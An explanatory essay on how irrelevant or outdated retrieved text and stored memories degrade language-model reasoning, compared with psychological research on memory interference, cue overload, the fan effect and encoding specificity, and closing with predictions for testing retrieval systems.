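# How irrelevant retrieved context degrades AI reasoning, and what research on memory interference predicts

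## What is irrelevant retrieved context, and where can it do harm?

Irrelevant retrieved context is text that a search system or memory store has added to a language model's prompt but that has no bearing on the question. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the model's context, which is the question and everything added to it. Irrelevant text in the context often makes the answer worse, even if every fact the model needs is there too. People have a similar problem, which psychologists call interference, when older or similar memories get in the way of the one they are trying to recall.

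In one arithmetic problem, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4. The model correctly calculates her balance as 65 + 15 − 4 = $76. When the problem also includes the irrelevant sentence that her mother's monthly rent is $10, the model subtracts the $10 and answers $66, even though the rent doesn't affect Lucy's account.

The example comes from *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), the first systematic test of the effect. They used templates to add one irrelevant sentence at a time to 100 grade-school word problems, which produced 58,052 variants, and tested 4,000 of them. With chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its steps before the answer, accuracy fell from 95.0% on the original problems to 72.4%. The model answered only 6% of the problems correctly whichever sentence they added. Nearly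 every problem therefore had at least one version that the model got wrong, so the lower average did not come from a few problems failing every time. Accuracy fell further when the added sentence was on the problem's topic or reused a character's name.

Later work on the same kind of problem, grade-school arithmetic, has had mixed results. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, added clauses that look relevant but don't change the answer, and every model they tested got significantly worse. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, found that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.98 without irrelevant sentences and 0.97 with them, and Google's gemini-2.5-flash stayed at about 0.94, while the cheaper gpt-4o-mini fell from 0.89 to 0.68. (The scores with added sentences give more weight to the heavily altered problems.)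 Grade-school arithmetic is easy, though. On a harder mix of eleven datasets, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found that Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when they added misleading text written to resemble the question.

### How the text gets there

Shi and colleagues added the irrelevant sentences on purpose, but in a working product a retrieval system adds such sentences as a side effect of searching for useful text. The usual setup is called retrieval-augmented generation, after *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, by Lewis and colleagues (2020). A retriever fetches passages, and a generator (the language model) reads them along with the question.

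Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, built a retriever that shows the steps plainly. First comes the store. They cut the English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, and a neural network called an encoder turned each passage into a list of 768 numbers, its embedding. One can think of an embedding as a position in a space where texts about similar things lie close together. When a question arrives, a separate encoder turns it into 768 numbers as well, and the system scores every passage by the dot product of the two lists (multiply the numbers pairwise, add up the results):

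sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Because the system compares embeddings, it can match a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* to a passage about the "villain Sauron", which a keyword search would probably miss. It then returns the k highest-scoring passages, where k is typically between 20 and 100.

It returns k passages whatever those scores are. If the store holds nothing on the subject, the twenty least distant passages come back all the same. The training method gives the scores little absolute meaning anyway. Karpukhin and colleagues train the encoders by lowering the quantity

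−log [ e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + Σ e^(s⁻)) ]

where s⁺ is the score of the right passage for a question and the s⁻ are the scores of wrong ones. Add ten points to every score for that question and the quantity stays exactly the same. So the training rewards a good ordering of passages within one question, and it has no direct interest in whether a given score means "relevant" from one question to the next. *Semantic Recall for Vector Search* (2026) has a good phrase for what can fill the list once the useful items run out: "the mathematically closest noise".

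Designers can add a gate, a rule that decides which stored items enter the model's context. *CALMem* (2026), a memory design for chat assistants, compares the query with every stored item by cosine similarity (the dot product of their vectors after scaling both to length one), discards items scoring below 0.4, and returns at most five of the rest.

The software then pastes the surviving items into the context, and the model processes the question and the retrieved passages as one long sequence of text. Attention moves information between positions in that sequence. At each position, an attention head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one. The weights add up to one, and the head passes on a mixture of the information at those positions, in proportion to their weights. If a head puts 0.8 of its weight on the question and 0.2 on an irrelevant passage, roughly a fifth of the mixture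 comes from that passage. The standard formula never yields a weight of exactly zero, so the model has no clean way to exclude a passage and can only make its weight small. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, traced part of the lost accuracy to a small set of attention heads.

An assistant's long-term memory works similarly, but it draws on old conversations instead of encyclopedia articles. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves individual topics as a user chats and can also search past chats by retrieval-augmented generation. Each project has its own memory, which acts as a coarse filter because notes from one project can't enter another. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT builds many of its memories in the background from past chats. Some memory text is added without a search. In an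 older version of Claude's memory, still available on Enterprise plans, a summary of past chats goes into every new conversation outside a project, regardless of what the user asks.

Retrieved memories often help. In an example from OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, a user who once mentioned liking Thai food may get Thai suggestions when asking about lunch. OpenAI also gives an example where a memory leads to a wrong answer. A user mentions being in Singapore, flies home, and later asks for take-out that is still open, and the assistant lists all-night places in Singapore. The note was true when the user wrote it and is about the right thing, the user's location, but it is out of date.

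### Text that helps, text that misleads, and text about computers

Irrelevant context varies widely. The Singapore note, for example, has little in common with the rent of Lucy's mother. Kukreja and colleagues sort context into five kinds. They put a short text of each kind before the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" and record the change in the model's raw score (its logit) for "Berlin".

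| Kind of context | Text placed in front | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| States the answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Contradicts the answer | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |
| Concerns a related matter | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Coherent but unrelated | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Coherent but unrelated, longer | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
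| Random | "Calculator." | −0.2 |

These scores are logarithmic, so a change of −2.3 cuts the odds of "Berlin" about tenfold relative to any word whose score has not changed. Oddly, a remark about computer simulations does nearly as much harm here as a false statement about Munich. This is only one example, so the ranking may not hold for other questions.

The line about Paris raised the score of "Berlin", presumably because it shows the model what sort of word should come next. It may well have raised the score of "Paris" too, and the table doesn't show which gained more. In question answering, related text can do harm. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) pairs the question of when Abraham Lincoln was born with a passage saying that his son Robert was born on August 1, 1843. The passage contains the right surname and a birth date, but the date is the wrong answer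 to the question.

A distractor is any text that isn't needed to answer the current question. A competitor is a distractor that resembles the needed item (the target) or is linked to the same cue. Robert Lincoln's birthday, Munich and the old Singapore note are competitors, while the sentence about computers is only a distractor.

### Search, selection and use

A wrong answer from this pipeline can originate in three places, each with a different remedy.

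The search may fail to return the target. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues found the answer in the top 20 passages for 78.4% of questions. For the other 21.6%, none of the 20 passages the model received contained the answer. Retrieving 100 passages raised the success rate to 85.4%, but it also gave the model 80 more passages for every question, most of them presumably distractors.

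The model may also mistake a competitor for the target, which is a failure of selection. This can happen when both are in the context. It can also follow a failed search, so when the store lacks the target, the model may confidently give a wrong answer. Better search doesn't automatically fix this. Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages a retriever ranks highest are also the most likely to mislead the model. Adding a reranker, a further model that re-sorts the results, made the irrelevant passages near the top even more misleading. Their explanation is that a passage the retrieval system mistakes for relevant has a fair chance of misleading the model too.

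Lucy's bank balance is a failure of use. The context contains every needed number and the model reads them all correctly, but its reasoning goes wrong because it adds an extra subtraction. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, traced failures of this type in Llama-3.3-70B to the point where the model plans which operations to perform. A neutral clause containing the same numbers did less harm, so the presence of extra numbers can't be the whole cause. Irrelevant text may also cause errors in the arithmetic. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that it affected both the choice of reasoning path and the calculations along it.

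Final accuracy alone can't distinguish these failures, so a test must also check what was in the context. *The 99% Success Paradox* reports a test, similar to an agent choosing among tools, in which raising the number of retrieved items from 10 to 100 brought search success to 100%, but the model's accuracy fell by 10–16%. Failed search can't explain that drop, but the results don't show whether the model picked wrong items or reasoned badly with the right ones. Newer tests include this check. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Needle's Illusion*, measure access to evidence separately from use of it, and Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, keep the evidence in an agent's memory while irrelevant sessions accumulate around it.

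### Hits, false alarms and d′

A gate like the 0.4 cutoff in *CALMem* can exclude the target or admit something useless. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of human memory, provides a way to count both errors. A hit occurs when the gate admits the target, and a false alarm occurs when it admits something even though the store holds nothing relevant. Top-k retrieval alone has a false alarm rate of 100% because it always returns something.

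Take some invented numbers. Suppose targets score 0.60 on average and competitors 0.45, and both kinds of score follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. The discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d′ = (0.60 − 0.45) / 0.10 = 1.5

With the cutoff at 0.40, the gate admits about 98% of targets, but when the store holds a single competitor and no target, it admits the competitor 69% of the time. Raising the cutoff to 0.65 lowers that false alarm rate to about 2%, but it also lowers the hit rate to 31%. Every other cutoff also trades hits against false alarms. Moving the cutoff doesn't change the scores, so d′ stays at 1.5.

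Better separation between target and competitor scores would help. If competitors averaged 0.30, d′ would be 3, and a cutoff of 0.45 would admit 93% of targets and only 7% of competitors. Competitors are troublesome because they resemble the target, so their scores are close to the target's and d′ shrinks.

This arithmetic is the same whether the scores come from a computer or from a person's sense that something is familiar. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) use that fact in *The Interference Gap* to fit one signal detection framework to human memory and retrieval-augmented generation in matched tasks.

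## How do older memories interfere with recall in people?

Interference is proactive when earlier learning makes later material harder to recall, and retroactive when later learning makes earlier material harder to recall. According to MacLeod's *Interference theory*, a history of the field, John Bergström's experiments from 1893 seem to be the first on memory interference. Bergström timed people as they sorted 80 cards into piles by the word or picture on each card. He then shuffled the deck, moved the piles to new places and timed them again. The second sort took considerably longer, and people often put cards where the piles used to be. Their memory of the old places slowed them down, not tiredness, because people whose second deck had different words or pictures sorted it about as fast as the first.

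### Earlier lists and earlier trials

For decades afterwards, most researchers studied retroactive interference. If someone learned a list in the laboratory and had forgotten much of it a week later, researchers blamed whatever the person had learned during that week. Underwood disputed this in a 1957 paper. He gathered every experiment he could find in which people recalled a final list 24 hours after learning it, provided he could tell how many lists they had learned before it. He plotted recall against the number of earlier lists and found that the more lists people had already learned, the less they recalled of the last one.

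In an experiment by Greenberg and Underwood (1950), people learned ten pairs of adjectives until they got eight right, and two days later they recalled about 70% of them. They then learned further lists the same way, and recall fell with each one, to about 25%. They had to reach the same standard on every list, so poor learning of the later lists can't easily explain the drop.

Underwood concluded that earlier researchers had overestimated the normal rate of forgetting, perhaps threefold, because their subjects had nearly always learned many other lists before the one they were tested on. Hermann Ebbinghaus, whose steep forgetting curve of 1885 still appears in textbooks, tested only himself and memorized a very large number of nonsense syllables in the process.

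A similar mistake turned up in short-term memory. Peterson and Peterson (1959) read people three consonants, made them count backwards so that they couldn't rehearse, and then asked for the consonants. Recall was almost perfect after 3 seconds of counting and below 10% after 18, which looks very much like a memory fading by itself. But those figures are averages over many trials. Keppel and Underwood (1962) looked at the first three trials separately. In one of their experiments, recall levelled off at 99% on the first trial, however long people counted, and at only 58% by the third. The passage of time can't account for that difference, since the delays were the same. They described "a severe proactive effect produced by a single prior item". (Fading may still play some part in forgetting. Wixted (2004) notes that psychologists once almost universally rejected the idea and now treat it as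 a possible contributor again.)

Wickens, Born and Allen (1963) then found that the build-up depends on similarity. They saw very little forgetting when the material changed from trial to trial. In the design that grew out of their work, people get three fruits to remember on each of three trials. On the fourth trial, some get three more fruits and others get three animals. People recall the animals much better, an improvement that Wickens and colleagues called release from proactive interference. Both groups have nine earlier words in memory and have been at the task equally long, so the amount stored can't explain the difference. The release is usually large when the words change in meaning and small when they change in length.

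Researchers first assumed that release from interference happens during study, perhaps because a new category is easier to take in. Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle (1972) tested this by having people study the names of outdoor games in the first three trials and indoor games in the fourth. The difference was so slight that people who weren't told about it got no benefit. Recall improved when the experimenters pointed it out before the fourth trial, and also when they pointed it out only after people had studied the words, just before recall. The words were already in memory by then, so the hint must have helped people retrieve them. Wickens later accepted this view, writing with two colleagues in 1981 that a person first retrieves "the address of the set" and not the individual items.

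### Cue overload

Watkins and Watkins (1975) attributed the build-up to what they called cue overload, in which a cue becomes less effective as more stored items become attached to it. By the fourth trial of fruits, the cue "fruit" covers twelve words, whereas "animal" covers only three if that trial switches to animals. In a thesis on the principle, Gardiner (1983) points out that the words a person has already given as answers probably add to the load.

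In a second paper, Watkins and Watkins (1976) applied the idea to retroactive interference. People studied six words they would have to recall, then six more from either the same category or a different one. They recalled more of the first six when the category name covered only those words than when it covered all twelve.

*Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966) reports a larger experiment that separates the effect of how many words share a cue from the effect of list length. It tested 929 high-school students on lists of 12, 24 or 48 words, grouped into categories of one, two or four words. The students heard each category's name before its words. At recall, half got the category names as cues and half got a sheet of blank lines.

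Once students had recalled at least one word from a category, they recalled about as many of its words from a 48-word list (2.18 on average) as from a 24-word list (2.21). Cohen (1966) had found the same constancy for lists of 35, 53 and 70 words.

The number of words per cue did seem to matter. Students given the category names recalled fewer words when the list had four words per category than when it had one, at every list length. Tulving and Pearlstone suspected that this decline was partly an artifact of using short lists with few categories, so it isn't the best evidence for overload. In *Cued recall and free recall…*, Earhard tested overload more directly. She gave people the first letters of words as cues and varied the number of words per letter from 1 to 12. People recalled fewer words when more of them began with the same letter.

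The total number of stored memories does matter when the cue is vague. On the list of 48 words from 48 different categories, students with blank sheets recalled about 16 words, and students with the category names recalled about 35. Those extra 19 or 20 words must have been in memory all along. With a blank sheet, the student's main cue is "the words I just heard", which covers all 48. On this account, a larger store of memories interferes with recall to the extent that more of them match the cue.

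Cue overload also explains the odd finding that hints can make recall worse. Slamecka (1968) found that people shown part of a list recalled less of the rest. Watkins (1975) found that words from the same category have this effect even if they were never on the list. Each extra word adds another item under the cue. Of these experiments, Watkins's is probably the closest to what happens when a search system adds a competitor to a model's context.

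The principle doesn't specify which cue a person is using, so researchers can always choose the cue that fits the result, and Gardiner warns that this makes the principle circular. For example, people recall a smaller share of a long list than of a short one, and the usual explanation is that they rely on a cue like "the last list", which a long list overloads. But if people could use that cue, the lists before it shouldn't interfere, and in Underwood's data they do. The principle also couldn't predict some results in Gardiner's own experiments, where recall depended on how typical each word was of its category as well as on the number of words under the category name.

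### The fan effect

Cue overload, as Watkins and Watkins stated it, means that a cue works less well when more items are attached to it, but it doesn't specify how much less. Anderson (1974) studied a version of the problem that allows a more exact answer. People learn sentences that put persons in places, such as "The lawyer is in the park". Some persons appear in one place and others in several. The number of facts attached to a person or place is its fan. When people later judge whether they studied a given sentence, a larger fan makes them slower and less accurate.

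ACT-R, a computational theory of human thought that grew out of Anderson's work, captures this in one line:

S_ji = S − ln(f_j)

Here S_ji is the strength of the association from cue j to memory i, S is the strength when the cue has only one fact attached, and f_j is the fan. The logarithm has a fairly intuitive explanation. If a person is linked to f equally likely facts, the chance that any one of them is needed is 1/f, and the logarithm of 1/f is −ln(f).

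With S set to 3 (an arbitrary choice), the rule gives these strengths:

| Facts attached to the cue | ln(f) | Strength of each association | Loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.00 | – |
| 2 | 0.69 | 2.31 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

Each doubling of the number of facts lowers the strength by 0.69, which is ln(2). Going from one fact to two adds one competitor, while going from four to eight adds four, so the first competitor lowers the strength the most and each further one lowers it a little less. The strength keeps falling as facts are added. With S at 3, it reaches zero at about 20 facts and then turns negative, which suggests that the formula is unreliable for very large fans. The formula doesn't include the total number of memories.

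Guo and colleagues repeated Anderson's design with 112 people. The participants studied 60 sentences for five seconds each, did two minutes of arithmetic, and then judged 120 sentences. Some of these were false sentences that recombined people and places from the study list, so every part was familiar and participants could reject them only by remembering the pairings. Accuracy was 91.2% with one fact per person, 82.4% with two and 71.8% with four.

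People's d′, a measure of how well they tell targets from competitors, was 2.84 with one fact, 2.21 with two and 1.67 with four. It fell by 0.63 at the first doubling and 0.54 at the second, which is close to the equal steps that the rule predicts. Three points are too few to prove that the curve is logarithmic, and Guo and colleagues didn't test people with eight facts. The exact steepness of the decline is less certain than its shape, because they report a slope of 0.41 per unit of ln(f), which would mean a drop in d′ of only 0.57 from one fact to four, about half of the 1.17 they measured.

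### Outdated pairings

In the fan experiments, every fact about the lawyer is still true. But often a new fact replaces an old one, as when a friend changes phone numbers, and the old one can stay in memory surprisingly long. Underwood (1948) taught people one set of answers to a series of cues, then a second set to the same cues. Five hours later, they recalled the second set better. After two days, they recalled both equally well, because they had forgotten part of the second set and none of the first.

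Replaced items also leave traces in working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. In *Updating of working memory* (Oberauer and Vockenberg, 2009), people remembered several letters or patterns, each in its own position, and replaced them with new ones up to 20 times in a trial. Sometimes a replaced item came back. People took it in faster if it reappeared in its old position than in a different one, so they must have kept some memory of the old pairing of item and position, which they no longer needed.

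People likely limit interference by actively removing old pairings as they update. If every replaced item stayed at full strength, 20 old items would be competing for recall by the end of a long trial. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2013), in *Removal of Information from Working Memory*, developed a method to separate this removal from the other steps of updating.

Removal would make interference level off. Suppose, for illustration, that each update at a position leaves every older pairing there with 30% of its previous strength. Measured against a fresh pairing, the total leftover strength would be 0.30 after one update, 0.30 + 0.09 = 0.39 after two, and about 0.42 after three, and it would never exceed 0.43. Without removal, it would grow by one with each update.

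As expected, recent competing memories interfere more than old ones. Mercer, in *Familiarity influences on proactive interference in verbal memory*, showed people eight items per trial and then asked whether a probe item was among them. Participants made more errors when the probe came from the previous trial than when it came from an earlier one.

The evidence for such a plateau is indirect and comes from tasks that last seconds, but across days, recall in Underwood's collection kept falling as people learned more lists. Bugelski (1948) found that words from the first list still intruded when people were learning their tenth. People also cannot completely discard items when told to. Muther (1965) gave people 20 items and told them they could forget 10. They remembered the other 10 considerably better than people who had to remember all 20, but not as well as people who had seen only 10.

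### Does a longer list harm recognition?

Most of the experiments so far ask people to produce the target themselves. In a recognition test, people see an item and decide whether they studied it. The item itself is a very specific cue, so the rest of the list shouldn't matter much. Some early results support this. Heine (1914) found strong retroactive interference when people had to recall nonsense syllables and none when they had to recognize them. But later researchers often found that people recognized words from long lists less well than words from short ones, which would mean that storing more items impairs recognition.

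Dennis and Humphreys (2001) argued that most of the effect of list length came from how the experiments were designed. A long list takes longer to study, so more time passes on average between seeing a word and being tested on it, and people's attention is more likely to wander. With controls for such differences, they found little sign that length mattered. Dennis, Lee and Kinnell (2008) reached a similar conclusion. In Dennis and Humphreys's model, a test word brings to mind the earlier occasions on which the person met it, and the difficulty is telling whether the study list was one of them. On this account, someone hesitates over "chair" because they have seen the word in too many other places, and the other words on the list have little effect.

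Criss, Malmberg and Shiffrin (2011) replied with evidence that other items do interfere. They found that people become less accurate as a recognition test goes on, in several kinds of test and after longer delays. They explain this with a model called REM, in which memory holds an incomplete and partly wrong copy of each studied item. A person compares the test item with all these copies and answers "old" if the best match is good enough. People also store test items that seem new, and each addition makes it harder to match later test items correctly.

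A gradual change in the person's mental context might also explain the decline, as Dennis and Humphreys's side could argue. To test this, Malmberg, Criss and colleagues (2012) used Wickens's change of category in a recognition test, and accuracy recovered after the switch. They argue that a change of context alone can hardly explain the recovery. The result is good evidence that similar items interfere with recognition, but it also suggests that dissimilar items interfere much less, which is fairly close to what Dennis and Humphreys's side has maintained about list length.

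Endress and Potter (2014) come closest to testing the effect of size alone. They showed people sequences of pictures of everyday objects, each for a quarter of a second, then asked whether a given picture had appeared. When every trial used new pictures, people were almost as likely to remember any one picture from a long sequence as from a short one. When the trials reused pictures from a small set, people's memory showed its usual limits. Both camps can explain this, since a reused picture has appeared on many earlier occasions and has also left many near-identical copies in memory.

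Recall may well differ from recognition. Wilson and Criss (2017) note that the two often produce different patterns of results, and that psychologists have mostly built separate models for them. A person who has to produce an answer from a vague cue is like Tulving and Pearlstone's students with their blank sheets, who found each word harder to recall when the list was longer.

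## What makes a retrieval cue specific, and what does that predict for machines?

Tulving and Thomson (1973) found a case where a hint was a better cue for a studied word than the word itself. This is surprising because if someone has studied "water", showing them "water" and asking whether they studied it should work at least as well as any hint.

*Encoding specificity revisited* (2012) describes a four-step experiment. People first studied pairs such as whisky–WATER. They had to learn the word in capitals and were told that the other word might help them later. They then saw new words, such as "lake", and wrote down six words that each one brought to mind, which often included "water". Next, they circled any words they had written that they recognized from the study list. Finally, they saw "whisky" again and tried to recall the word that went with it.

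People circled only 24% of the studied words they had written down, but recalled 63% of the studied words from the original cues. So a person could look at "water" in their own handwriting, fail to recognize it as a studied word, and then recall it in response to "whisky".

Many psychologists at the time thought that people recall something by thinking of candidates and then recognizing the right one. Fowler (2011) explains in *Discrimination Problems in Context-Dependent Memory* that, on this view, people can't recall more than they can recognize. Tulving and Thomson instead proposed encoding specificity, the principle that a cue works to the extent that its information was stored with the item. When "water" appeared next to "whisky", people stored it as something to drink. The cue "lake" made them think of water as something to swim in, which matched that memory poorly.

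Recognition varied a lot from word to word. People recognized "queen" more than half the time, but nobody recognized "water" or "cold". *Encoding specificity revisited* tests whether a change of meaning explains this. Some people studied "woman" with a word of similar meaning (milkmaid) and others with a contrasting one (groom), and they later wrote it down in response to either "female" or "man". Recognition was 46% when both words were similar in meaning to "woman" and 53% when both contrasted with it. When the relation changed, recognition was 32% in one direction but 46% in the other. A change of meaning is probably only part of the explanation.

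Santa and Lamwers (1974) objected that Tulving and Thomson's subjects may just have been confused by the task. Wiseman and Tulving (1975) made sure that people understood it and got a similar result, according to Fowler. Muter (1978), in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, found that people also fail to recognize names they can recall when there is no study phase. His 54 subjects tried to recognize famous surnames and then to recall them from cues. They had failed to recognize 53.4% of the names they later recalled. A surname alone fits many people, which may be why it was a worse cue than a hint about one of them.

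A strict version of the principle would make any unstudied cue useless. Thomson and Tulving (1970) found something close to that. After people had studied train–BLACK, the cue "white" didn't help them recall "black", although the two words are strongly associated. But other experimenters found that strong associates worked better than weak ones whichever cue people had studied, so the strict version is probably wrong.

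### When a close match doesn't help

Fowler points out that encoding specificity is a yes-or-no condition: some of the cue's information must be in the memory. Many psychologists also assumed that the more closely a cue matches a memory, the better people recall it. Nairne (2002), in *The myth of the encoding-retrieval match*, argued instead that the match alone predicts very little, and that researchers should look at how much "diagnostic information" a cue gives about the target. *Testing the Myth of the Encoding-Retrieval Match* (Lu and Goh, 2009) gives the example that knowing a boy is in school uniform helps you find him in a room full of adults, but not in a school cafeteria.

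Poirier, Nairne and colleagues (2012), in *Memory as Discrimination*, express the argument as a simple rule:

P(target) = match with target / (match with target + sum of matches with competitors)

Suppose a cue matches the target and each of ten competitors at 0.9. The chance of retrieving the target is 0.9 / 9.9, or about 9%. Raising every match to 1.0 leaves that chance unchanged. A weaker cue that matches the target at 0.3 and each competitor at only 0.01 raises it to 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%.

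The effect of giving a person both cues depends on how the matches combine, which the rule doesn't specify. The numbers below are invented.

| Cue | Match with target | Match with each of ten competitors | Chance of retrieving the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Distinctive | 0.3 | 0.01 | 75% |
| Both, if matches add | 1.2 | 0.91 | 12% |
| Both, if matches multiply | 0.27 | 0.009 | 75% |

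If retrieval adds the cues' match strengths together, a shared cue, which matches every item equally, makes a good cue almost useless. If retrieval multiplies them, the shared cue has no effect, because it scales every item's match by the same amount.

Lu and Goh tested this with 40 students, who studied ten word pairs at a time, such as abort–DONKEY. At recall, some trials gave only "abort", while others added "a four-footed animal". When the other nine target words were unrelated to animals, the extra cue raised recall from 24% to 37%. When all ten were animals, recall was 28% with or without it. The two cues therefore seem to combine more by multiplying than by adding. With "abort" as the only cue, having nine other animals in the list did not measurably reduce recall (28%, against 24% with unrelated words), so similar items seem to interfere only when the cue also matches them.

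In a second experiment, Lu and Goh made the competitors match every type of cue about equally well. Recall fell overall, but the cue people had studied still worked best, at 24%, compared with 16% for a strong associate they hadn't studied and 1% for a weak one. So a closer match helps, as long as it doesn't help the competitors as much.

Poirier and colleagues looked for cases where a closer match does harm. In one of their four experiments, people learned that Luke was mild, gentle and bright, while Sophie was chaotic, fair and bright. They took 1.88 seconds on average to name Luke from a trait only he had, such as "mild", and 2.15 seconds when "bright" appeared beside it. They took 1.83 seconds when they saw two traits that only Luke had, so reading a second word doesn't explain the delay. The other three experiments also found that a shared cue slowed people down. Accuracy hardly changed,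 but the subjects had only three or four targets to remember and had practised them thoroughly.

One of these experiments also tested pairs of shared cues. People learned the names of four rooms, each with a bed, a bookcase and a sofa. Each bookcase belonged to one room, but each bed and each sofa belonged to two. Together, a bed and a sofa identified a single room. People got 98% right from the bookcase, in 1.44 seconds, but 84% from the bed and sofa, in 2.52 seconds. So two shared cues can work worse than one specific cue, even when together they identify a single item.

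### Do people suppress competitors?

When a cue brings several memories to mind, a person has to settle on one. The simplest account of how this happens is competition, as in Nairne's rule, where stronger memories interfere with weaker ones. The other account is inhibition, where people actively suppress the competing memories, making them harder to recall for a while.

The main evidence for inhibition is retrieval-induced forgetting, in which recalling one thing makes people forget related things. People study pairs such as METAL–iron, METAL–silver and TREE–birch, practise some of them by completing "METAL–ir__", and later try to recall them all. Practising "iron" makes "silver" harder to recall than if they had practised no metals. In an experiment by Goodmon and Anderson (2011), people recalled 81% of the practised words, 68% of the words from unpractised categories, and only 55% of the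 unpractised words from practised categories.

The best evidence that inhibition causes this forgetting is probably that people also forget after practising with an impossible cue, such as "FRUIT–wu__", which fits no fruit. They have no answer to strengthen, but they still have to reject the fruits that come to mind. Competition can explain the original result, because practice strengthens "iron", which then comes to mind first and blocks "silver". But it also predicts forgetting when people study METAL–iron again, since that strengthens "iron" too, and experimenters have found none.

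Defenders of competition can answer some of this. Newer models separate the strength of a memory from the strength of its link to the occasion, and practice and restudy may affect the two differently. Disrupted plans for recall may also cause part of the forgetting, since people forget less when they practise words in the order they studied them. Students with ADHD show the usual forgetting when the final test gives only category names, but less when it also gives the beginnings of words. If ADHD weakens inhibition, as some researchers suppose, blocking may cause much of the forgetting on tests that give only category names. Inhibition and blocking may well both contribute to forgetting.

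A basic dense retriever scores each stored item separately, so a search for "iron" doesn't change the score that "silver" will get next time. The retriever therefore has no counterpart to lasting suppression. Items do compete within each search, since only the top k reach the model.

### When to retrieve at all

People also don't search their memory all the time. Lu, Hasson and colleagues (2022), in *A neural network model of when to retrieve and encode episodic memories*, trained a neural network to decide when retrieval is worthwhile. The network processes a series of events, a bit like visits to a coffee shop. At each step it observes one fact, such as the weather, and predicts what will happen next, such as the barista's mood. It receives a reward for a correct prediction, a penalty for a wrong one, and neither for "don't know".

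The network has a working memory for the current event and a store with a snapshot of each earlier one. At every step, it also sets a gate, a number that raises or lowers the activation of all stored memories together. The active memories then compete, and a mixture of them, weighted toward the more active ones, goes into working memory.

Lu and colleagues based their test on an experiment in which people watched a *Twilight Zone* episode in two halves, either back to back or a day apart. They imitated the day's gap by wiping the network's working memory between two related events. The store contained a useful memory of the first event and a misleading memory of something else. The network opened its gate less when working memory already held the facts it needed, and more after the wipe. Brain scans of the viewers showed a similar difference, with activity in the hippocampus, which is important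 for retrieving memories, much more closely linked to activity in the cortex when people returned after a day.

The network learned this because retrieval is risky. When it already has the right facts, it has little to gain from retrieval, and the misleading memory can overwrite those facts. When Lu and colleagues raised the penalty for mistakes, the network waited longer before retrieving, which gave it more facts for telling the two memories apart. But by waiting, the network loses the rewards for correct predictions that an earlier retrieval would have allowed. After the wipe, it answered "don't know" 0.3% of the time with no penalty and 15.8% with the highest one. It was also more cautious if its training had involved very similar memories.

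What is stored also matters. When Lu and colleagues saved an extra snapshot halfway through each event, later predictions got worse. They attribute this to a greater risk of retrieving the wrong memory.

Guo and colleagues cite this model for a kind of gating in which people actively suppress competing memories. The model includes suppression between memories, but Lu and colleagues built that suppression in as a fixed part of retrieval. The learned gate affects all memories alike, so it can't give the right one an advantage. The model therefore explains when to retrieve, and it isn't evidence for either side of the inhibition dispute.

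### Six predictions for machines

If interference works in a similar way in language models with a store, the human results suggest six predictions. They are a derivation from those results, and the psychologists didn't make them about language models. (Guo and colleagues list six predictions of their own, but most of those are about people.)

1. Similar items do more harm than unrelated ones, as they did for Wickens's subjects. To test this in a model, one would keep the target in the context and add either competitors or the same amount of unrelated text. The prediction fails if the unrelated text does just as much harm, as it nearly did in the "capital of Germany" example.

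2. The loss follows the logarithm of the number of items per cue, and the total size of the store doesn't matter. Going from one matching item to two should lower d′ about as much as going from four to eight. Adding any number of items that don't match the cue should cost nothing. Evidence against this would be a loss that grows by the same amount with every competitor, or one that grows with the store while the number of competitors stays fixed. Larger stores usually contain more competitors, so a test has to count them.

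3. A more distinguishing cue restores recall without any deletion. The category names did this for Tulving and Pearlstone's students. For a machine, one could add a detail to the query that only the target has, such as a date. If accuracy recovers only after someone deletes the competitors, the prediction is wrong. A detail that the target shares with all its competitors should help little or not at all. If it helps just as much, closeness of match matters more than Nairne thought.

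4. A change of category or format frees recall. After a long run of similar records, a model should do nearly as well on a record of a new kind as if the earlier ones weren't there. The improvement should be larger for a change in meaning than for a change in appearance, as it usually is for people. If the new record is as hard to recall as another of the old kind, the amount of text is probably to blame and not its similarity.

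5. Errors are mostly older values of the same thing. Like Bergström's card sorters, a model that gets a user's current address wrong should tend to give a previous address, and not someone else's or an invented one. The comparison has to allow for chance. If a tenth of the addresses in the context are the user's old ones, a model that picks wrong addresses at random will still give an old one about a tenth of the time. A rate no higher than that would count against the prediction.

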